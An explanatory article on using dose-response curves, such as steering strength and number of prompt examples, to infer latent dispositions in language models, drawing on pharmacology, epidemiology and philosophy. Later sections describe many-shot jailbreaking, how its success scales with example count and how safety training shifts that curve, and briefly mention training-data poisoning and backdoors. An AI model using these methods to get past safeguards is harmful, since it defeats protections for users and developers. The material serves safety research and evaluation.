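# Dose-response curves as evidence about latent dispositions in language models

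## What are a dose, a response and a disposition in a language model?

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of whatever produces it. Pharmacologists draw such curves for drugs, epidemiologists for hazards such as tobacco smoke, and researchers now draw them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The dose is the measured size of an intervention on the model. It can be how strongly an experimenter alters the model's internal workings, how many examples the prompt contains, or how much training data of a certain kind the model has seen. The response is the measured behaviour at that dose, for instance the share of answers that contain flattery.

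Many of these experiments test for a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A model may answer a thousand ordinary questions without flattery and then, after a slight push, flatter in nearly every answer. The push may have revealed an existing tendency or created a new one. The difference matters to anyone judging a model's safety from its ordinary behaviour.

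### How a model works, and how researchers push it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each token's score. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

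The model turns the prompt into scores through dozens of layers of computation. Each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The model's weights determine how each layer transforms the activations it receives. These weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers.

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations at some layer to make a concept or trait more prominent. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used a common method to build theirs. They ran the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaged the final-token activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. If *v* is the original activation and *d* is the difference, steering replaces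 *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*. The dose is the multiplier *m*, called the steering strength. A value of *m* means little without the length of *d*, since a vector twice as long needs only half the strength to produce the same change in the activation.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, without any change to its weights. A model given several questions answered in rhyme will tend to answer the next one in rhyme. Many-shot prompting uses dozens or hundreds of example exchanges, and the dose is the number of examples.

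Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Researchers often use low-rank adapters to reduce the computing resources needed. They freeze a weight matrix *W*, train two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and use *W* + *BA* in the layer's computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The dose in fine-tuning is the number or share of training examples of the relevant kind, or the number of training steps.

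Poisoning means planting examples in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Without the trigger, the model can look normal.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security holes may begin to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The dose (bad code) and the response (general malice) are so different that one might suppose something already in the model connects them.

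### The parts of a curve

Most of the vocabulary comes from pharmacology. Farinde's Merck Manuals entry, *Dose-Response Relationships*, describes a curve by its potency (where it lies along the dose axis), its ceiling (the greatest attainable response) and its slope (the change in response per unit of dose). For language models, it is also useful to define the baseline (the response at dose zero) and the onset dose (the smallest dose at which the response clearly exceeds the baseline).

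The usual measure of potency is the half-maximal dose. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire define it for a drug as the concentration that produces half the maximal effect. When the baseline is above zero, the halfway point lies midway between the baseline and the ceiling. If a model flatters in 2% of answers at zero dose and levels off at 82% as the dose rises, the half-maximal dose is the one at which it flatters in 42%.

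A drug can be more potent than another and still have a lower ceiling, as in Farinde's comparison of three hypothetical drugs. Similarly, a steering vector that works at a tiny strength may never produce as much flattery as one that needs a larger strength.

The measured onset dose is somewhat unreliable because it depends on sample size. If none of 100 sampled answers is flattering, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 is flattering, that limit falls to 0.3%. A larger sample can detect rarer flattery, so the measured onset may move to a smaller dose even though the model is the same.

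Pharmacologists also separate graded responses, which vary continuously, such as a fall in blood sugar, from all-or-none (or "quantal") responses, which either occur or do not, such as a convulsion. An experimenter can turn a graded response into an all-or-none one by choosing a cut-off. In Pharmacology Canada's *Quantal Dose Response Curve*, for example, a patient taking the diabetes drug glimepiride counts as responding if blood glucose falls by 1 mmol/L, and the curve shows the share of patients who respond.

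Language-model studies often make the same conversion from graded to yes-or-no responses. A second model may score each answer for flattery from 0 to 100, and the researchers may then report the share of answers above 50. Bigelow and colleagues avoided the cut-off by asking a model whether a given statement was something it would say and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from its output. This method can detect a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1%, which a count of 100 answers would probably miss.

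Most measured curves have one of three rough shapes. Some rise steadily until the response reaches its ceiling. Some have a threshold, a narrow range of doses across which the response goes from near zero to near its maximum. Others overshoot, meaning that beyond a peak, a higher dose weakens the target behaviour or turns it into something else, often gibberish. Careful studies therefore score coherence (whether an answer is intelligible and relevant) separately from the trait.

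The choice of axis can change how a curve looks a lot. For example, a response that follows the simplest drug equation, dose divided by (dose + 100), reaches 9% of its ceiling at a dose of 10, 50% at 100 and 91% at 1,000. The curve is steepest at the start and then flattens when plotted on an ordinary axis. The same numbers form an S, with a flat beginning and a steep middle, on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in dose takes up the same distance.

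### Why equal pushes can have unequal effects

Even on an ordinary axis, the scale of probability can make a threshold appear when nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 2 units to −4.6 gives −2.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 7%. Adding the same 2 units to 0 gives a probability of about 88%. Both additions multiply the odds by *e*², or roughly 7.4, but the first raises the probability by 6 percentage points and the second raises it by 38.

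For a choice between two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", the log-odds are also the difference between the scores the model gives them before the softmax. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves *e* raised to that difference. Any intervention that adds a fixed amount to the difference therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering does approximately this over a moderate range of strengths, and that its effect on the log-odds adds to that of prompt examples.

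The table follows a push that grows in equal steps, for behaviours that start out at different levels of rarity.

| Total push (log-odds units) | Baseline 0.01% | Baseline 1% | Baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 36% | 98% |
| 6 | 4% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 23% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a tester reads 100 answers at each dose for the behaviour with a baseline of 0.01%. More likely than not, the tester finds no cases at pushes of 0, 2 and 4. The tester then finds about four cases at 6 and about 69 at 10. The results look like no effect followed by a jump, even though the push increased in equal steps.

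The dose needed to make a behaviour common rises slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. A behaviour that starts at 1% needs a dose of 4.6 units to reach 50%, while one that starts at 0.01%, a hundred times rarer, needs 9.2 units, which is only twice as much.

### What it means to have a disposition

Philosophers have argued for most of a century over what it means to ascribe a disposition to something that is not displaying it. Their usual example is a fragile glass that nobody has struck. On the simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the Simple Conditional Analysis, an object is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* were the case. On this account, the glass is fragile because it would break if struck, and a model is disposed to flatter poets if it would flatter a user who showed it a poem.

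The conditional and the disposition do not always go together. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile, and the packing is said to mask its fragility. Safety training might likewise mask a disposition if it leads a model to refuse a harmful request while leaving intact whatever would have produced the harmful answer.

The opposite failure also occurs, when something would give the response but lacks the disposition. For example, a dead electrical wire may be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is now dead. Philosophers call the device a fink, and fine-tuning can resemble one, since a procedure meant to test for a tendency may create it. Something can also mimic a disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it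 would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard the sound and tore it apart. A steering vector strong enough to force the same words out of any model would likewise produce only a mimic of a disposition to say them.

Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, don't accept these cases. They reply that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. The two sides could agree about what a language model would output and still describe its dispositions differently. One would say that the model has a masked disposition to help with crimes, the other that it has a disposition to help with crimes once someone removes its safeguards. So a description such as "disposed to flatter" is incomplete unless it states the conditions, including any steering or special prompt.

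A further difficulty, which matters more for curves, is that dispositions come in degrees but a conditional is only true or false. One glass can be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, therefore tie a disposition to many conditionals. On their proposal, an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the specific ways of being dropped, each with its own height, angle and surface. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. This Achilles' heel does not make the block fragile, because a single case is too small a share of the ways it could be dropped. By the same reasoning, one bizarre string of characters that makes a model produce abuse is weak evidence that the model is disposed to be abusive.

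Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, found a gap in this account. Suppose an object has a 99% chance of breaking in every possible drop. On the standard reading of conditionals such as "if it were dropped this way, it would break", each one is false because the object might not break. The object would therefore satisfy none of them and count as not fragile at all. Vetter instead counts fully specified cases, each with its outcome settled, and asks in what share of them the object breaks. Language models are like this object because they draw their tokens at random. The share of flattering answers over many prompts and many runs is a fair stand-in for Vetter's proportion.

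It is only a stand-in, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a principled way to weigh infinitely many possible cases against one another. Experimenters face the same problem when they choose test prompts, and a different choice can give a different degree of disposition.

A disposition is latent when ordinary conditions do not bring it out. For a deployed model, ordinary conditions are roughly the prompts that users send, with no steering and no further training. It is therefore hard to show that a model lacks a disposition. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the winter 2024 round of the research programme MATS, points out that a tester who fails to find a dangerous capability can never be sure that no prompt would elicit it.

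Talk of latent dispositions tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One sense of "disposition" is that the model can produce the behaviour. Taken literally, this is nearly trivial, because the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so every text is possible. It is more informative when the behaviour takes skill. The MATS post describes a steering vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, that raised a small model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. Random disturbance does not teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had much of the ability.

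Another claim is that the model tends to produce the behaviour, which concerns how often it does so under stated conditions. The small model could do the arithmetic but mostly got it wrong on its own.

The strongest claim is that the model holds an internal structure that drives the behaviour. Philosophers call this the causal basis of a disposition, meaning the property that, together with the stimulus, is enough to produce the manifestation or a certain chance of it. In a fragile glass, it is the arrangement of molecules. A language model's complete set of weights trivially qualifies, so the claim is only interesting if it is about something narrower, such as a direction in the activations that represents flattery and that the model also uses when nobody is steering it. The philosopher David Lewis added that the object must keep the relevant property throughout the test. Steering and prompting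 meet this condition for the weights, which they leave unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have taught the model the behaviour rather than elicited it.

### The gradient as evidence of a cause

Two measurements, one with the push and one without, are enough to show an effect. The case for measuring a whole curve comes from epidemiology. Austin Bradford Hill's *The Environment and Disease* (1965) lists nine considerations that help to decide whether an association is causal. The fifth is the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Hill's example was the yearly death rate from lung cancer among British doctors, which was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill argued that if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the causal explanation would have had to be much more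 complicated.

Later writers give the gradient less weight. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, warn that it can easily arise from confounding, where a third factor drives both exposure and disease. In their example, overcrowded housing is a cause of both alcohol use and tuberculosis. If the most crowded households drank the most, tuberculosis would rise with alcohol use even if alcohol were harmless. A real cause also doesn't always produce a gradient. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites inhaled steroids for asthma, whose effect is presumably causal although researchers have found no dose-response relationship with lung function. Hill himself thought none of his nine considerations was indisputable or required.

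Experiments on language models avoid the worst of this because the experimenter sets the dose. Hill expected experiments to provide the strongest support for a causal claim, and here they do. If behaviour changes reliably when the only difference is an added steering vector, then the vector caused the change, whatever the shape of the curve.

A problem similar to confounding remains even when researchers set the dose themselves, because raising the dose also changes other things. A stronger steering vector adds more of the trait, but it also disturbs the activations more. A prompt with 200 examples of rudeness is also very long, and more steps of training on harmful data also mean more training overall. Researchers therefore need a comparison that matches the disturbance but leaves out the content. For steering, this is the random-vector control, which repeats the procedure with a vector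 of equal size in a random direction. The MATS post reports that random vectors as large as its effective ones typically produced bland rephrasings of the unsteered answer, if they changed anything. The effective vectors also had a middle range of strength, between no effect and gibberish, where the text was fluent and clearly different. The author had the impression that random vectors had no such range.

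A clean control of this sort shows that the direction matters, but not what it acts on. Pharmacologists have the same problem, because a curve that fits the equation for two substances competing for one binding site can also arise when they bind at different sites. In a language model, suppose the response is the probability of answering "Yes" to statements typical of a narcissist. A vector that strengthened some internal representation of narcissism would raise that probability along a smooth S-shaped curve. A vector that only raised the score of the word "Yes" would also produce an S-shaped curve, possibly identical at every dose, because adding a fixed amount to the score adds the same amount to the log-odds.

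Bigelow and colleagues balanced their questions so that a bare preference for "Yes" would not be mistaken for the personality. The answer that fitted the personality was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so such a preference would raise the score on one half by roughly as much as it lowered it on the other. Balancing does not distinguish a model that has taken on a narcissist's outlook from one that has inferred that it should play a narcissist, because both would answer the questionnaire in the same way at every strength.

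## How does behaviour change as a steering vector is made stronger?

As a steering vector gets stronger, the target concept usually appears more often until it is almost always present. But most of the individual words that express the concept become more common and then rarer again. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived both patterns from one formula for a simplified language model, then looked for them in eleven real models.

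### Building the vector and adding it

Like Bigelow and colleagues, they steered with difference-of-means vectors. To build one for joy, they had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, write 500 texts expressing joy. For comparison, they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model under study wrote from an empty prompt. They ran each text through the model under study and averaged its activations at one layer over all tokens, whereas Bigelow and colleagues had used only the final token. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the two sets' averages.

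Steering adds *αv* to the activation *h* at that layer for every token of a new prompt, where *α* is the steering strength. A negative *α* pushes the activation away from the concept.

### A model simple enough to solve

Real language models are transformers, which have so many interacting parts that nobody can write down exactly how the output depends on the steering strength *α*. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore worked with a much simpler model.

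The model's vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens of only one concept, and only that concept affects what comes next. Each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model has no layers. It stores a list of numbers *h* for each context and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get each token's score. The model is perfectly trained, so its probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data.

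Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. No list of tokens makes up "evil", for instance. The simplification is useful because it reduces steering to addition. Since *W*(*h* + *αv*) = *Wh* + *αWv*, each unit of strength changes a given token's score by the same amount in every context.

For a token *z*, that amount is *M*(*z*) plus a constant that is the same for every token and so cancels in the softmax. *M*(*z*) is the average of log *p*(*z*) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. If "ecstatic" has a 1% probability after every joyful text and a 0.1% probability after every other text, its *M* is ln 10, or about 2.3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call *M* the token's log-odds, although it compares the token's probability in two kinds of context rather than comparing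 *p* with 1 − *p*. In their model, every token of the target concept has a positive *M*, and every other token has an *M* of zero or less.

Steering then multiplies each token's original probability by exp(*αM*), and the softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*z*, *α*) = *p*(*z*) exp(*αM*(*z*)) / Σ *p*(*z′*) exp(*αM*(*z′*))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### One push, two curves

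Suppose there are only three tokens. A and B belong to the target concept and C does not. Their starting probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, and their values of *M* are 2, 1 and 0. At *α* = 2, steering multiplies the starting probabilities by *e*⁴, *e*² and 1, which gives weights of 54.6, 66.5 and 90. These add up to 211.1, so B's probability is 66.5/211.1, or about 31.5%.

| Strength *α* | A | B | C | A and B together |
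|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As steering strength increases, the target concept, A, rises steadily towards 100%, while B rises to about a third and then falls almost to zero. If A were "ecstatic" and B were "happy", counting all joyful words would give a steady curve, while counting only "happy" would show an overshoot in the same experiment.

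B's probability falls even though its weight keeps growing, because A's weight grows faster. In general, the slope of a token's curve is its current probability times its *M* minus the average *M*, where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token's probability rises as long as its *M* is above the average. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high *M*, so the average rises with *α* and eventually exceeds the *M* of every token except those with the highest *M*. In the example, the average passes B's value of 1 at a strength of about 2.25, where B peaks at 32%. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower *M*, so they peak earlier than any token inside it.

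The curve for a whole concept follows a similar rule. If *F* is the concept's total probability, its slope is *F*(1 − *F*) times the gap between the average *M* inside the concept and the average *M* outside it. For the target concept the gap is always positive, so *F* always rises. If the gap were constant, the concept's log-odds would rise in a straight line and *F* would follow a logistic curve, which is a symmetrical S, but the gap usually changes. In the example it grows from 1.1 at zero strength to 1.45 at *α* = 2 and 1.94 at *α* = 5, because A displaces B within the concept. This makes the S a little lopsided, so a curve can steepen faster than a logistic one without a switch inside the model.

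For two single tokens, the log-odds of one against the other change by exactly *α* times the difference in their *M*. Bigelow and colleagues found roughly this relationship in real models and explained it with a Bayesian model, which the next section covers.

As steering gets stronger, the probability of a non-target concept falls throughout if all its tokens have the lowest values of *M*. If its tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest values, the probability may rise before it falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe these intermediate concepts as returning to their unsteered level, but under their formula the probability goes to zero at both extremes of steering strength.

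### The cost of a stronger push

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually come next (lower is better). Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that for small *α*, cross-entropy increases by about ½*α*² times the variance of *M*, averaged over contexts. The increase has no linear term because a perfectly trained model already minimises cross-entropy, so the slope at *α* = 0 is zero.

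Small pushes therefore raise cross-entropy very little. In the three-token example, suppose that the unsteered percentages are also the true frequencies. Cross-entropy then rises by 0.0006 at *α* = 0.1 and by about four times as much, 0.0025, at *α* = 0.2. The probability of the target concept goes from 10% without steering to 11% and then 12%, in nearly equal steps. An experimenter can thus change behaviour measurably before doing much damage, and cross-entropy is a poor detector of an onset dose. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) extends the point to any measure that treats pushes in opposite directions alike, since the slope of such a measure at *α* = 0 would probably also be zero.

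At the other extreme, the simplified model puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest *M*. A real transformer reaches a different limit because it normalises its activations, rescaling them to a standard size before each step of computation. The added *αv* carries through to the final layer, but the later layers can add only a limited amount because they work from rescaled inputs. As *α* grows, *αv* becomes much larger than both their contributions and the original activation. The last normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction, which the model converts into scores for the next token.

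In the limit of large steering strength, the prompt has no influence on the output, and cross-entropy levels off. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for the joy vector, and "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for the medicine vector. Such responses show which words a vector promotes in that model, but they are hardly evidence of how the model tends to treat any particular request.

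### How eleven real models behaved

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. All are small by current standards. The twelve concepts were mostly traits, such as evil, lying, optimism and sycophancy, but they included three topics: mathematics, coding and medicine.

The probabilities of single tokens changed much as the theory predicts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted the tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. Most of their probabilities rose and then fell as the strength increased, and a few rose throughout. When the researchers steered an early layer, however, many of the tokens that became more probable were unrelated to the concept. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, and found that it was U-shaped around a strength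 of zero and flat at large strengths.

The concept curves were less regular. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, 384 in all, and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each one expressed the concept. The share judged to express it usually followed an S-shaped curve, though the appendix says only that this prediction was "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. The curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. At some strengths, the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the output became strings of punctuation.

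One departure from the S-shaped curve came from the judge model. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge, with examples of sadness and gloom that should not count, removed most of it. Several other judge models that could follow instructions reproduced the S-shaped curves, while a small one without instruction training gave unreliable scores.

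The standard instruction also told the judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A model that only repeated "murderous" would score 100% for evil, so part of the flat top of the S may be gibberish. These curves therefore can't show whether a coherent evil character persists at high strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, found that whole traits rose and then fell, which a later section examines.

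### Reducing the curve to a slope

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) proposed summarising the dose-response curve in one number, before there was a theory of the whole curve. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behaviour such as seeking wealth or accepting a change of goals. Each question had one option that fitted the behaviour and one that did not. They measured the response as the score of the fitting option's token minus the score of the other option's token, which equals the log-odds between the two.

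They measured the average response at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds. The slope does not measure the starting point, so a model that seeks wealth in most of its answers can have the same steerability as one that almost never does.

Behaviour often changes roughly linearly as a steering vector is made stronger. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered towards care, fairness and sanctity, a straight line accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the response. Tan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a fit. A linear response to gentle steering on familiar prompts is only weak evidence for the view, held by many researchers, that models represent each concept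 as one direction with the same meaning throughout activation space, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range.

A harder test used different prompts, such as ones telling the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Datasets with steeper slopes under the original prompts tended to have steeper slopes under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the new prompt alone changed the model's behaviour. This weakens the case for using steering to find dispositions that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

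### Inputs that move the other way

Tan and colleagues also fitted a line to each question separately, and the slopes varied widely. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the target behaviour less likely. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. Steering at a strength of 1 moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

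A mean slope doesn't show how the effect varies between questions. A mean of 0.2 could come from a thousand questions that each have a slope of 0.2, or from 600 with a slope of 1 and 400 with a slope of −1. In the first case the vector has a weak, general effect, and in the second it has a strong effect whose direction depends on the question. If, as Vetter proposes, a disposition depends on the share of cases that would show the behaviour, the two results differ greatly.

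In the simplified model, a vector adds the same amount to the score of the token "A" on every question, which could explain such a split. Tan and colleagues had randomised the options, so a vector that only favoured "A" would have a positive slope on about half the questions and no effect on average, as with Bigelow and colleagues' balanced statements. To get a clearly positive average on a balanced test, the later layers of a real model must combine the added direction with the content of the question. In this respect, a positive average slope on balanced questions is better evidence about a representation than a rise in words related to the concept, provided that random vectors of the same size don't also produce such a slope.

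The slopes seem to mix both effects. Tan and colleagues balanced the letter of the fitting option and whether it stood for "Yes" or "No", but found that both still strongly affected how well steering worked. The vector worked better when the fitting answer was "B" in a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, and when it was "A" in one about the model's awareness of being a language model. These details of format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

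In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at the usual strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always changed the log-odds between the answers, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off the subject. A few prompts respond only at such a strength, and their responses are weak evidence that the model already had the tendency.

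### What a shallow or negative slope can mean

A shallow slope might mean that the model barely represents the behaviour, or that the researchers found the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found that datasets easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so the slope seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Perhaps both models learned similar concepts from similar text. Whatever the reason, a slope that varies so little between models is poor evidence about the dispositions of any one model.

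Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a property of datasets that is related to the slope of the dose-response curve. They tested six models on 38 datasets and compared the slope with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the squared distance between the average positive and average negative activations, and the noise is the total variance of the activations within the two groups. The ratio is therefore high when each group is tightly clustered and the two groups are far apart. Its correlation with the slope was 0.76, and almost as high after they controlled for the dataset or the layer.

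Part of this correlation could be trivial, because a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same nominal strength. To check this, Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the slope from the squared length alone on the personality datasets. The full ratio predicted it better in five of the six models.

They then made artificial activations containing the concept and many other features, so they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-of-means vector matched that direction. It was much more weakly correlated (−0.33) with the number of other features active at once. This suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a bad estimate of the concept's direction. If so, a flat curve is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. However, the artificial data involved no language model, and the result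 for real models is only a correlation. Bhattarai and Alhanai also fitted their slopes to averages over questions, so their measure doesn't distinguish a weak effect from a strong one that often acts in the opposite direction.

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same examples using seven prompt styles and found that all seven worked about equally well on average. Yet the vectors often pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, at which point the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If such different vectors can have similar average effects, a good slope does not show that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses for the behaviour.

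A vector that identifies a concept well may not produce it when used for steering. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an experiment with probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a trait from a model's activations. The probe for judging risk was more accurate than the one for deference. Steering for deference worked, but steering for risk judgement only suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it.

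Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept but reduce its expression when added to the model. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, in three models and for five concepts. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B gave a higher reading to a wealth-seeking answer than to a contrasting one 97% of the time. When they added this vector, wealth-seeking fell with every increase in strength.

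Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors and picked the clearest, so their examples don't show how common the problem is. A second experiment suggests that it isn't rare. They took a standard method that steers many heads at once, choosing those that best detect the concept, and reversed each vector that weakened evidence of the concept in later heads. This improved the method in 27 of 30 comparisons. A falling curve may therefore mean only that the experimenter pushed in the wrong direction.

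## How does behaviour change as examples are added to the prompt?

Adding examples of a behaviour to the prompt usually makes a language model more likely to continue that behaviour, though each further example tends to have less effect than the one before. Much of the evidence comes from many-shot jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak puts a long series of invented exchanges before the real request, each showing an assistant complying with a request it should have refused.

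Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how models' answers change with the number of examples in the prompt. Five examples did not change Claude 2.0's answers to malicious requests, but 256 consistently did. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

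### A power law in the number of examples

Nothing at 5 examples and consistent success at 256 looks like a threshold. To see what happens in between, Anil and colleagues also measured the probability *P* that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. They reported −log *P*, which falls as the reply becomes more probable and changes measurably even when the reply is too rare to turn up in a sample. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

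−log *P* = *Cn*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, and the exponent *α* measures how quickly further examples help. *C* sets the height of the curve, and *K* is a floor below which −log *P* never falls. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −*α* and intercept log *C*.

Suppose *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. Then −log *P* is 8 with one example and halves each time the number of examples quadruples. With 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, the probability is 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. As with equal shifts in the log-odds, a small sample of answers could make this steady change look like a threshold.

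Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tests of general knowledge and common sense. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the errors of models that generate video. In one test, each doubling of the number of examples cut the error by 5.9%. We would therefore expect in-context learning in general to produce a power law for harmful answers, so the curve's shape provides little evidence about any harmful disposition.

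### What safety training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during two standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for them. Both raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly unchanged. Training models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts had the same effect.

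In the example above, suppose training doubles *C* from 8 to 16. With one example in the prompt, the probability of the harmful reply drops from 0.03% to 0.00001%, and a tester using short prompts would conclude that the behaviour had gone. But 256 examples now give the same probability that 64 gave before. When *α* is 0.5, the only effect of doubling *C* is to multiply the number of examples needed for any given probability by four.

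This suggests that the training made the disposition less likely to show without removing it. If training had destroyed whatever produces the harmful replies, we would expect further examples to stop making those replies more likely, and the line to go flat or level off at a high *K*. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in *K* either. The training acted more like packing around a fragile glass, which raises the force needed to break it.

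This argument has a gap, though, because the exponent measures how quickly a model picks up patterns from its prompt, including harmless ones. An unchanged exponent may only show that safety training left this general ability intact. A model with no tendency to insult anyone could presumably learn to do so from 200 insults in a row. The inference is safer when the answer needs something that the examples do not contain. Examples of an assistant complying with requests do not supply the facts for a different request, so an accurate answer shows that the model already had the knowledge.

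Later work also found that the exponent can change. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed the assistant returning to good behaviour after a run of bad examples. For insults, the slope of the fitted line went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. The slope was no longer negative on two sets of harmful questions held out of training. On a third set, from the same source as the training questions, it stayed at −0.011. They estimated that the attack would start to work again there at about 256 examples, four times as many as fit in the model's context window.

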